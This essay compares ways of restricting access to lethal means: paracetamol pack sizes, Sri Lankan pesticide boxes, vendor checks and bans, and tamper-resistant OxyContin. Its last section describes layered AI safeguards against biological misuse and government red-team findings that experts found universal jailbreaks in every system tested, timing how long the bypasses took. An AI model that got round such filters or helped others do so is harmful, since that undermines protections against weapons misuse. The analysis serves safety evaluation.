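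Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, including four of the five on medicines. A review needed only two critical weaknesses to receive this rating. Usually, the reviewers had not registered a protocol in advance and had not explained why they excluded each study. Some of the reviews were published before the main registry for protocols opened in 2011, or soon after. The rating is a good reason to worry that reviewers chose their studies selectively, but it doesn't measure the quality of the studies themselves. Nearly all of those studies were observational, which is a separate weakness.

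Only one review of medicines had a better rating. It covered 11 studies of restrictions on various drugs, including paracetamol, linked the restrictions to fewer suicides by poisoning, and found no evidence that people had switched to other methods. Switching was more common in some other cases. When countries made household gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries that the reviewers could assess, but bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduced overall suicide rates. A finding that people rarely switch from one method is therefore poor evidence about whether they will switch from another.

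### Australia's new limits

Australia tightened its rules on 1 February 2025. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's medicines regulator, reduced the largest pack that supermarkets and other general shops may sell from 20 tablets to 16. The largest pack that a pharmacy may sell without a pharmacist's supervision fell from 100 to 50. People who need regular pain relief can still get packs of up to 100 under a pharmacist's supervision.

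The tablets must also come in blister packs, so a person has to push each one out separately. The TGA encouraged supermarkets to sell one pack at a time and households not to stockpile, but it required neither. Australia's pharmacy limit is still well above Britain's limit of 32. Brand and colleagues note that Britain's pack limits are the loosest among the European countries that have them.

*'A big difference'* (Attwooll, 2025) reports that doctors welcomed the change, but in May 2026 Chidiac and colleagues still considered it too recent to evaluate fully. Their own data end in 2020. It may take years to tell from deaths whether the change worked. Paracetamol overdoses kill about 50 Australians a year, and chance would typically move that figure by about seven in either direction. A fall as large as the one Hawton and colleagues estimated would mean about 20 fewer deaths a year and should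 be detectable fairly soon. A fall of 10% would mean five fewer, and researchers would need many years of data to distinguish that from chance. Changes in the size of overdoses and in the number of people with liver damage should be visible earlier.

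## Pesticides: locked boxes, sellers' checks and bans

Britain kept paracetamol on sale but in smaller packs. Sri Lanka faced a harder version of the same problem, because many farming families kept pesticides at home and doctors could do little for people who had swallowed the most toxic ones. Researchers, manufacturers and officials there have tried locking pesticides away, training shopkeepers to turn away buyers at risk, changing a weedkiller so that the body absorbs less of it, and banning the most dangerous products. Only the bans were followed by a large fall in deaths.

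An estimated 110,000 to 168,000 people worldwide die by suicide with pesticides each year, according to Undark's *A New Strategy to Reduce Suicide by Pesticide Poisoning* (2021). International agencies, often with money from the pesticide industry, long promoted safe storage and limits on sales. Manufacturers have reason to prefer these measures to a ban because they keep the product on the market, but that motive isn't evidence of whether the measures work.

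### Locked boxes

Safe storage looked promising because so few families practised it. Hawton, Ratnayeke and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of acceptability and use of lockable storage devices for pesticides*, gave metal boxes to 400 Sri Lankan farming households. At the outset, only 1.8% locked up their pesticides, and nearly three-quarters said adults could easily get at them. Pilots like this one suggested that farmers liked the boxes, but the pilots were too small to show whether the boxes made poisoning less likely.

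*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a cluster randomised trial covering 53,382 households, with about 224,000 people, in a farming district with a high rate of pesticide poisoning. The researchers randomly chose 90 villages to receive lockable boxes and 90 to carry on as before. In the first group, they gave a box to 20,457 households that farmed or had recently used pesticides, then checked that families had installed it. For three years, staff who did not know which villages had boxes tracked poisoning cases through hospitals, police and coroners.

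People aged 14 or over poisoned themselves with pesticides 611 times in the villages with boxes and 641 times in the others. The adjusted rate was 7% lower with boxes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pearson and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall of about a third. Their result rules out a fall that large, but not one of 10%. Pesticide self-poisoning killed 47 people in the villages with boxes and 38 in the others, too few to tell whether the boxes affected deaths.

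A decline in families' use of the boxes is unlikely to be the main reason for the result, because the boxes worked no better in the first year than in the third. In five villages that researchers visited during the trial, 72% of households said they were using the locked box after one year and 76% after two. A much larger survey at the end found only 53% of households locking pesticides away, but that survey included many households that no longer stored any pesticide. Among those that did, 87% locked it away at least sometimes.

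Inconsistent locking may be part of the explanation. Someone has to lock the box after every use, for years, and a crisis may come when it is unlocked. The person in crisis may also be the farmer who holds the key. Pearson and colleagues point out that families can find it hard to hide a key from a vulnerable relative. A lock stops a toddler much better than it stops an adult in their own home, but pesticide poisoning among children was rare in this trial (18 cases with boxes and 15 without), so there was little for the boxes to prevent.

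Storage might still help as part of a larger programme. *Implementation of an integrated community based suicide prevention programme* (2025) describes a trial in Gujarat, India, that gave villages central pesticide stores, a programme in schools, and health workers trained to find and follow up people at risk. The trial combined these measures, so it cannot show the effect of the stores alone.

### Checks at the shop counter

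A locked box cannot help when someone buys a pesticide to poison themselves. Such purchases accounted for 14% to 20% of pesticide self-poisonings in Sri Lankan studies, according to *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* (Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave two hours of training to 28 sellers in 14 shops. The sellers learned to notice customers who were drunk or upset, ask questions that any farmer could answer, and respond to a worrying customer by, for example, suggesting that they come back with a relative.

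Before the training, three sellers said they had refused a sale in the previous three months because they feared the customer might self-harm. Three months after the training, 15 of the 25 sellers whom the researchers could interview again said they had refused such sales, turning away 21 people in total. The sellers had heard from neighbours that at least seven of these refusals prevented a suicide attempt. On four other occasions, sellers in town shops did not recognise the danger, and the customer went on to take the pesticide. Rural sellers knew most of their customers personally, while those in towns usually did not.

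These stories are encouraging, but the study was very small and had no comparison group. The sellers reported their own refusals to the researchers who had trained them. A seller who hears that a customer is alive and well can't know what that customer would have done with the pesticide. The pilot set out to test whether sellers would accept the training, and it showed that they will.

Screening is also limited in how much it can prevent. Weerasinghe and colleagues say that 72% of people who buy pesticide for self-harm are drunk, are not farmers, or both. If sellers recognised all of these buyers, and none of them found a pesticide elsewhere, screening would prevent only 10% to 14% of pesticide self-poisonings. That reduction would still justify a two-hour course.

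The burden of sellers' checks falls on customers who are turned away by mistake. *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm*, a review, summarises a comparison of 250 buyers in which 28% of those who bought pesticide for self-harm were drunk at the time, against 0.5% of the others. Drunkenness had a "positive predictive value" of 93%, meaning that 93% of the drunk buyers in the study were buying for self-harm. That figure depends on the study's mix of buyers, which the percentages imply was 50 people who had self-harmed and 200 who had not. In a real shop, people buying for self-harm are a far smaller share of customers. If they made up one buyer in a thousand, about 95% of drunk customers would have an innocent purpose. Refusing them all might still be sensible, since a farmer can come back sober the next morning, but false refusals matter much more when each one does greater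 harm, as can happen with the identity checks that AI companies use.

A full stepped-wedge trial began in 2019. Every area eventually gets the training, but in random order, so areas still waiting serve as a comparison. SLCTR's *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), the entry in Sri Lanka's trial registry, lists 30 areas, three years of hospital monitoring and a planned end in December 2022. The researchers will also count other forms of self-harm, to see whether people who are refused a sale turn to another method. The entry dates from January 2022, when the trial was still recruiting, and contains no results. Sri Lanka stopped all pesticide imports for several months in 2021, mid-trial, which will make any effect of the training harder to isolate.

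### A weedkiller meant to be vomited

Paraquat is a weedkiller with no proven treatment for people who swallow it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, its makers added a blue dye, a strong smell and a substance that causes vomiting. *Improvement in Survival after Paraquat Ingestion Following Introduction of a New Formulation* (Wilks, Fernando and colleagues, 2008) says that these changes probably helped to reduce accidental swallowing, but that nobody had shown they improved survival after deliberate poisoning.

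In October 2004 the manufacturer, Syngenta, replaced the paraquat on sale in Sri Lanka with a new formulation. It contained more emetic than the old one, plus a purgative and an ingredient that turns to gel in the stomach. The gel was supposed to slow absorption, giving the emetic more time to work. Wilks and colleagues compared 297 patients who had swallowed the old product with 289 who had swallowed the new one. The estimated share still alive after three months rose from 27.1% to 36.7%, or about 30 lives saved during the study. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 2 to 17 percentage points.

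Wilks worked for Syngenta, although most of the co-authors were university researchers with no such tie. Because the whole country switched at once, the study had to compare patients from before the change with patients from after it, and hospital care could have changed in the meantime. The improvement was still probably real. Patients who took the new formulation had swallowed somewhat less, but this explained little of the difference. The result also held when the researchers counted only cases where a chemical marker in blood or urine confirmed which product the patient had taken.

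Sources disagree about whether it was large enough to matter. *Paraquat at 63* (2025), a history of the product's regulation, concludes that the new formulation "failed to have a clinically significant effect". That seems too harsh, because doctors would welcome any treatment that saved one more patient in ten. But nearly two-thirds of the patients still died. In *New Formulation of Paraquat* (2008), Bateman called the study impressive but asked whether reformulation was a step in the wrong direction. Pearson and colleagues read the commentary as an argument for restricting access instead.

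If the new formulation needed more emetic, the old one may never have contained enough. The study can't show whether it did, because Syngenta changed three ingredients together. The share of patients who vomited within 15 minutes rose from 38% to 55%, so the emetic probably acted faster or more often, but the gel may have done more to keep people alive. Our World in Data's *Bans on highly toxic pesticides could be an effective way* (2025) considers the evidence for emetics limited. It gives two reasons they may not work well: people who mean to harm themselves may take more than an emetic can counter, and vomiting can start after the body has absorbed much of the poison.

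### Bans and the national suicide rate

Sri Lanka's Registrar of Pesticides had meanwhile been removing the most toxic products from the market since the 1980s. The national suicide rate had climbed for decades but stopped climbing after bans in the mid-1980s. According to Our World in Data, the first sustained fall began with a 1995 ban on the products in the World Health Organization's highest toxicity class, and the rate dropped again after another ban in 1998.

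In the mid-1990s, about 47 Sri Lankans per 100,000 died by suicide each year, one of the highest rates in the world, and pesticides accounted for roughly 80% of the deaths. By 2015 the rate had fallen to 14.3. Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate that the country's pesticide regulations saved 93,000 lives over 20 years.

That estimate seems to attribute almost the whole decline to the bans. Police figures imply about 8,600 suicides in 1995, 4,800 in 2005 and 3,000 in 2015. Interpolating linearly between those figures gives about 65,000 fewer deaths than if the number had stayed at its 1995 level, or closer to 93,000 after allowing for population growth. Some of the decline would presumably have happened without the bans, since Sri Lankans were getting richer and hospitals were improving. But the suicide rate had been rising before the bans, so it might have risen further without them.

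In the last round of bans, between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka phased out paraquat and two insecticides that had caused many of the remaining deaths. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of these bans more carefully in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*. They extended the 2001–2010 trend and compared it with police records for 2011 to 2015. In 2015, pesticide suicides were 51% below the projection (95% confidence interval 38% to 60%), or 937 fewer deaths.

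The gap widened over several years, from 10% in 2011 to 51% in 2015, although Knipe and colleagues describe it as a step change that better hospitals or falling unemployment could not explain. We would expect a gradual decline from a phased ban, as farmers used up old stocks, but it is also harder to distinguish from the effects of other gradual changes. Suicides by other methods did not fall, which is better evidence for the ban's effect, because a stronger economy should have reduced those too.

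Hospital records show that deaths fell mainly because pesticide poisoning became less lethal. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 79,780 patients admitted after deliberately poisoning themselves. After the bans on highly hazardous products, the share who had taken a pesticide fell by 18%, while the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. Most people who would have taken a pesticide apparently still did, but the products they took were much less likely to kill them. Michael Eddleston, a toxicologist who worked with the Sri Lankan regulator on the later bans, likewise says in the University of Edinburgh's *Turning the tide on pesticide suicide* that self-harm did not necessarily become rarer, but far fewer people died.

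The bans are hard to compare with the locked boxes. Pearson and colleagues mainly counted poisonings, fatal or not, and by that measure the bans would look much weaker too. They also ran their trial when the worst products were gone or disappearing, so even a successful box would have saved fewer lives than in 1995. The boxes were tested in a randomised trial, while the evidence for the bans comes from trends. The evidence still strongly favours the bans, because the fall in deaths was so large and followed several separate bans.

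### Displacement to other methods

Some people did switch methods. In 2015, suicides that did not involve pesticides were above the level Knipe and colleagues had projected, but the paper puts the excess at 645 deaths in the text and 394 in the main table. The table's figure fits better with the estimate for all suicides, which were 495 below the projection (95% confidence interval 191 to 828). If the table's figure is right, the additional suicides by other methods offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide deaths.

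The true share who switched methods could be smaller. The rate of suicide by other methods rose only slightly, from 9.9 per 100,000 in 2011 to 10.1 in 2015. Most of the excess comes from the researchers' expectation that this rate would keep falling. If it would have levelled off anyway, few people switched. In either case, fewer Sri Lankans died by suicide in total, which is the most important measure.

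Results in other countries vary. South Korea restricted paraquat with little sign that people switched to other methods. India banned one insecticide in 2011, and by 2014 pesticide suicides were 48% lower than expected, but total suicides were only 10% lower and the total for men hardly fell. The total fell less partly because pesticides accounted for only some suicides, but Our World in Data also reports a strong rise in another method over the same period. In Nepal the suicide rate did not change after bans, and swallowing banned pesticides was still one of the leading methods, so people could evidently still get them.

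China's decline was even larger than Sri Lanka's. By Eddleston's figures, suicides fell from about 180,000 a year in the mid-1990s to around 30,000 now. Eddleston says restrictions on pesticides contributed. Pearson and colleagues point to another cause, the move of hundreds of millions of people to cities, away from farms and the chemicals stored on them.

Noghrehchi and colleagues found that bans on less toxic pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning, and that a larger share of patients died after the bans. Farmers had probably switched to more dangerous products that were still legal. A regulator who restricts whatever is easiest to restrict may therefore push people towards something more dangerous.

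### What happened to the harvest

Farmers use pesticides to protect crops, so a ban that ruined harvests would have been hard to defend or keep. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, report that farmers switched to less toxic insecticides after the bans of 1995 and 1998. Rice yields kept rising gradually and did not drop suddenly after any of the targeted bans. However, better seeds or more fertiliser could hide a small loss in national yields. Our World in Data also notes that some replacements cost more or need more skill to use.

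In 2021 Sri Lanka banned all imports of fertiliser and pesticide, leaving farmers without replacements. The government wanted to save foreign currency and make farming organic. Yields collapsed, with some farmers losing more than half of their crop, and the government reversed the policy after seven months. The loss of fertiliser probably caused much of the damage, so this was not a clean test of removing pesticides. By contrast, the earlier bans had removed a few products at a time and left farmers with other pesticides to use.

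### Removing the poison and guarding it

Britain had already removed a poison from millions of homes. Household gas made from coal contained carbon monoxide, and in the 1960s and 1970s suppliers replaced it with natural gas, which contains almost none. People could cook and heat their homes as before, so they had no reason to keep the old gas. Pearson and colleagues cite Kreitman's 1976 study of the change, *The coal gas story*, as part of the evidence that restricting a common and deadly method can reduce suicides overall. Displacement is still a concern here too, as Steeg and colleagues' findings on household gas show.

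Pesticide bans, like natural gas, had an advantage over barriers because they did not depend on anyone in the household doing anything on the day of the crisis. A locked box works only if someone locks it every time, and a seller's check works only if the seller is paying attention and the customer shows some sign of distress. In interviews with Sri Lankan survivors, 85% said they had chosen their method because it was to hand. A ban can protect such people by ensuring that the nearest bottle is a less dangerous one, even if nothing stops them from reaching for it.

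The replacement therefore had to kill pests well enough that farmers would buy it instead of smuggling the old product, and be much less likely to kill a person. Some products, such as paracetamol, have no such substitute. Millions of people find paracetamol useful, which is partly why Britain limited pack sizes instead of banning the drug. The nearest equivalent to a ban for an AI model is filtering dangerous material out of its training data, which works only if the model stays useful without that material.

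Regulators also needed to know which products to remove and be able to keep them off the market. Eddleston and the Sri Lankan regulator used hospital records to identify the few pesticides that caused a disproportionate share of deaths. Sri Lankan law allowed only authorised shops to sell pesticides, and the government could stop imports. Nepal also banned some pesticides, but it evidently had less control over what farmers could buy.

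In September 2026, Bangladesh and India banned paraquat, joining more than 70 other countries, according to WHO's *Bangladesh and India ban toxic pesticide to boost suicide prevention* (2026). WHO expects the two bans to save thousands of lives without harming farm output. India's experience after 2011 is a reason to judge its new ban by total suicides, reported separately for men and women.

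## Tamper-resistant OxyContin and the move to heroin

Sri Lanka's pesticide bans saved lives partly because the products still on sale were less dangerous. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, an American opioid painkiller, made its tablets harder to tamper with. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but people who depended on it could turn to other prescription opioids or to heroin, which were no less dangerous. Researchers have found no convincing evidence that the change reduced overdose deaths nationally, and they still disagree about how much of the later surge in heroin deaths it caused.

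### What the new tablet could prevent

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. The tablet releases the opioid oxycodone slowly and relieves pain for up to 12 hours. Purdue marketed it aggressively while playing down the risk of addiction, and in 2007 pleaded guilty to misleading the public about that risk. Many people who misused OxyContin tampered with the tablets to get the whole effect at once, often by snorting or injecting the drug.

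The new version is hard to crush or dissolve, but someone who swallows it as prescribed gets the same pain relief. Opioids protected this way are called abuse-deterrent. The FDA approved the new OxyContin in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August and began shipping the new ones four days later, without public notice or a change in price, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018). This sudden switch is much easier to study than the gradual redesign of laundry packets.

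The new tablet made tampering harder but not impossible, and it did not protect people who swallowed too many tablets whole. Before the FDA approved it, agency staff warned in a December 2009 review that such people "would not be provided with any protection from overdose", according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. People who swallow the tablets whole may be a large share of those at risk. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that snorting, smoking or injecting pills played no part in most Canadian opioid deaths, which is one reason critics doubted a proposal to make tamper-resistant versions compulsory there.

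### Less misuse of OxyContin

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014 in the main national survey of drug use. Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis also found a decline when they surveyed people entering treatment for addiction. *Protocol*, a 2016 plan for a study of overdoses, notes that abuse of the drug fell and then levelled off.

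In 2013 the FDA let Purdue state on the label that the tablet should reduce abuse by snorting and injection. The agency also required four studies of abuse, misuse and overdose. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020) presented them to outside advisers ten years after the new tablet went on sale. The Hospitalist (2020) reports that most advisers thought the tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection of OxyContin, but not opioid abuse or overdose overall. According to *FDA Panel* (2020), a news report, 20 of the 28 advisers agreed that the tablet had reduced snorting and injection, two that it had reduced overall abuse, and one that it had reduced overdoses.

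Cicero and Ellis asked OxyContin users in treatment how they responded to the new tablet. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with another drug, and 70% of those had switched to heroin, or nearly a quarter of everyone surveyed. Only 3% said they had stopped taking drugs altogether. The sample was small (153 people according to Alpert and colleagues, 244 according to Evans and colleagues), and people in treatment probably had more serious addictions than most people who misused OxyContin.

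Few people who misuse painkillers ever take heroin. Evans and colleagues found that under 1% of those who had misused painkillers in the past year said they had tried it, although such surveys miss many heroin users. But 1% of the 10.3 million Americans who misused prescription opioids in 2014 would be about 100,000 people, and heroin killed just over 10,000 that year. A move to heroin could therefore barely show up in a survey of painkiller misuse and still have a large effect on deaths.

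### Heroin deaths after August 2010

Heroin deaths rose from 1.0 per 100,000 Americans in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after a decade of little change. Both teams of economists studied the new tablet as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare what happens in places that an outside event affects to different degrees.

Alpert and colleagues reasoned that the new tablet should have the largest effect in states where the most people had misused the old one. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin death rates before 2010 were almost unrelated to that share. From 2011, they rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and the gap kept widening. By 2013, a state one standard deviation above the average for misuse had about 0.57 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people,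 which is large compared with a national rate of about one before the change.

Alpert and colleagues estimated a small fall in other opioid deaths, but could not distinguish it from zero. Deaths from oxycodone and similar prescription drugs probably fell, while deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl may have risen. The researchers found no significant change in total overdose deaths and concluded that the new tablet "simply shifted deaths from one drug to another". That is a reasonable reading, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall in the total.

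Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the new tablet may explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison between states. It extrapolates to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, although even in Illinois misuse was nearly half the national average. The paper also describes the increase in deaths as threefold in one place and as 101% in another, and the 80% estimate depends on the smaller figure.

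Evans and colleagues estimated when the trends changed, allowing for a break at any time from 2009 to 2011. For oxycodone shipments, the most likely date was the third quarter of 2010. For heroin deaths, it was September 2010, the month after the switch to tamper-resistant OxyContin. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn in the same quarter, so a general crackdown on prescribing is unlikely to explain the break.

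They then divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the switch. Where both had been high, heroin deaths accelerated most, and the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster than before. The combined rate grew more slowly in the other three groups. The contrast was clearest between high-oxycodone states with many heroin deaths and those with few. The new tablet may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find, but not where it was common.

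Their summary says that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Nationally, they could not rule out one-for-one replacement, but they did not show that it happened.

### Was it the tablet?

Heroin was already becoming easier to get. Mexican suppliers had spread into suburbs and rural areas, and prices had been falling for three decades. A 2016 review by Wilson Compton and colleagues argued that the rise in heroin use began before the new tablet. Alpert and colleagues reply that a slight increase from 2007 does not explain such a sharp upturn in 2010, and that heroin prices did not fall more in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. These are good answers to the claim that supply alone caused the upturn. But they don't show that the tablet would have had the same effect without a growing heroin trade, and the results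 for the state groups in the other study suggest that it would not.

Fentanyl, which dealers increasingly mixed into heroin, spread too late to explain the first few years of the rise in heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues excluded data from 2013 onwards from their main analysis to avoid its effect. Florida's crackdown on opioid sales is harder to rule out, because the state was closing hundreds of clinics that sold opioids freely, including to visitors from other states. But its strongest measures came in the second half of 2011, about a year after tamper-resistant OxyContin was introduced in August 2010. Between that month and the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 3.5-fold even in states with little connection to the Florida clinics, compared with 4.5-fold in states whose residents used them.

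*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) presents the most serious challenge. It uses newly released records of every oxycodone sale to separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which other companies sold without tamper resistance. OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Purdue had added friction to one product among many, much as an AI developer does when users can download an open-weight model instead.

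Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas. They estimate that generic oxycodone replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in areas with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose most where people had been more exposed to generic oxycodone, and exposure to OxyContin did not predict the rise once they controlled for generics. When they left generics out of the analysis, they reproduced the earlier finding that OxyContin exposure predicted the rise. They found no significant increase in heroin deaths linked to either drug until 2012, which does not fit well with an immediate move to heroin.

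However, their measure of generic oxycodone misuse is indirect. The national survey did not ask about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, arguing that many people use those names for generic pills. Misuse of OxyContin and of generic oxycodone also tended to be high in the same places, which makes it difficult to separate their effects. Alpert and colleagues had adjusted for misuse of painkillers in general, and OxyContin misuse still predicted heroin deaths. But that category includes many drugs besides oxycodone, so the adjustment does not fully separate the effect of OxyContin from that of generic oxycodone.

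A later study of West Virginia also provides evidence against the new OxyContin tablet as the cause of the shift to heroin. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) examined 9,419 opioid deaths between 2005 and 2020 to find which date best fitted the shift from prescription opioids to heroin and fentanyl. The peak in opioid shipments to the state, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted better than the release of the new OxyContin a year earlier. This evidence is fairly weak, because the result depends on dating the peak by the number of tablets shipped. When the researchers used the tablets' total strength instead, the peak fitted worse than the OxyContin date.

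The new tablet probably pushed some people to heroin, since users reported switching and heroin deaths began to rise just after it arrived. The evidence that it caused most of the heroin epidemic is much weaker. But Zhang and Guth's objection doesn't show that the tablet saved lives. They also found no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths, which they attribute to people moving to other pills instead of heroin.

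### Infections and the later rise in overdoses

Besides causing deaths, a move to heroin can spread hepatitis C, a liver infection passed on through shared needles. *A Transitioning Epidemic* (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019) found that infections increased faster after 2010 in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. The paper uses the same comparison as the heroin study, so the same objection about generic oxycodone applies. If the link is causal, the new tablet did harm even in the years when total overdose deaths stayed level.

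Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and reached a bleaker conclusion. In states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the reformulation, deaths involving fentanyl and other synthetic opioids grew faster from 2013. Deaths involving cocaine later did too, mostly among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid. A state one standard deviation above the average for misuse had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, counting all drugs. They argue that the new tablet enlarged the illegal market, which dealers then supplied with fentanyl.

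That may be partly right, but Powell and Pacula's national estimate is hard to believe. It implies that the new tablet more than doubled the overdose death rate by 2017, and that deaths would have declined after 2010 without it. They acknowledge that this requires extrapolating well beyond their data. With only 50 states and the District of Columbia to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of a tablet introduced in 2010 from other reasons fentanyl reached some regions sooner than others.

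Researchers are still studying the effects of the reformulation. A 2026 paper, *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment and food pantry participation*, extends this work to arrests, crime and family hardship.

### Opana ER

Another tamper-resistant opioid, Opana ER, seems to have changed how people took the drug rather than which drug they took. Endo Pharmaceuticals reformulated the slow-release oxymorphone tablet to make it harder to crush, and people who misused it then moved from snorting it to injecting it. Investigators linked injection of the drug to an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER because its benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and Endo did.

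The outbreak also depended on people sharing needles, so the tablet was not its only cause. But judged only by how many people snorted Opana ER, the tablet would have counted as a success. By contrast, the FDA's studies of OxyContin found that injection of that drug fell, so a result for one tamper-resistant tablet may not hold for another.

### People already dependent, and people who might have started later

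Most of the deaths in the first few years were presumably among people who already misused opioids when the tablet changed. A dependent person has a strong reason to look for a substitute because withdrawal makes it hard to quit. A teenager who has never tampered with a pill has much less reason to look for heroin. If the new tablet kept some people from starting, the benefit would appear slowly, because the deaths it prevented would have come years later, after those people became dependent.

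Both teams of economists acknowledged this possibility in 2018. Alpert and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistant tablets might do more good in countries where opioid misuse was only beginning. Evans and colleagues thought the number of people misusing opioids had probably fallen, but they roughly estimated only about 120 fewer overdose deaths a year in the long run. They also thought the transition could take a decade or more, because people who die from heroin have typically used it for five to ten years.

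Powell and Pacula looked for the benefit and found no sign of it. First-time admissions to addiction treatment for heroin and other opioids rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. This counts against a large fall in new dependence, but the test is imperfect because people can enter treatment years after they first take a drug, so many of these patients may have started before 2010. The growing illegal market could also have drawn in new users and hidden a reduction in the number who started with OxyContin.

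Purdue was the only company making tamper-resistant oxycodone until 2016, and most of the oxycodone sold in those years was generic. A new user in 2012 could easily have started with a generic pill instead of OxyContin, so even a long study of the OxyContin change would not show what would have happened if every opioid tablet had become harder to tamper with at once.

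## AI refusals and filters against biological misuse

AI developers can change their safeguards every day and watch people try to get past them, whereas Purdue changed one tablet and could not see what people did next. The leading developers do both to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Government testers have still found a bypass in every system they have tried, though the best-protected systems now take an expert hours to bypass instead of minutes. How much this delay helps depends on how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, which nobody has measured well.

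### How the layers work together

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a fairly complete set of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests that could help with large-scale harm. One filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer, together with the request, before it reaches the user. Both filters log what they block. If an account keeps making suspicious requests, the developer suspends it, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a staff member reports the user to the authorities. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

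The developer also pays people to report bypasses. It adds every bypass it learns about to the training data for the model and the filters, and updates both every 24 hours.

Each layer catches some of what another misses. If a model refused nine in ten dangerous requests, a filter caught nine in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But a person looking for a bypass searches for requests that get past both, so the protection against a determined user is weaker than this calculation suggests. A toddler can try a bottle cap a hundred times without consequences, but logs and bans make repeated bypass attempts risky because each failure gives the developer more evidence against the account.

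Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that when a filter blocks a request to its Fable 5 model, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A false refusal is therefore less disruptive, since the user still gets some answer. The stakes are high enough to justify a cautious filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

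### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has experts pose as attackers and look for a "universal" bypass, one that works across a range of dangerous requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the experts found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to find a bypass varied widely. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a bypass for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about forty times as long. The institute attributes the increase to the extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added and to their greater effort to find and fix bypasses.

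The two times measure slightly different things. On the earlier system, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while on the later one, the expert took seven hours to develop a new bypass. The later system was clearly better protected, but if the expert had published the new bypass, the next person might have needed only minutes to use it until the developer fixed the weakness.

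Two systems do not establish a general trend, and some other recent systems could be defeated with basic, widely available bypasses. Even well-protected models were often much easier to bypass on subjects other than biology, and some answered certain dangerous requests without any bypass. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

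The timed test for safety caps uses ordinary children, whereas the institute used experts. Using experts makes sense when one person's success can help everyone else, but it can't show how many ordinary users would give up. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar bypass. A test closer to the packaging one would give a large group of novices a fixed time to find a bypass, then show them a published one, as the tester shows the children how a pack opens, and let them try again.

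The packaging test also has a legal pass mark and a panel of adults who must be able to open the package. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that AI developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. Even a good result would be only indirect evidence about harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

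### Safeguards on newer models

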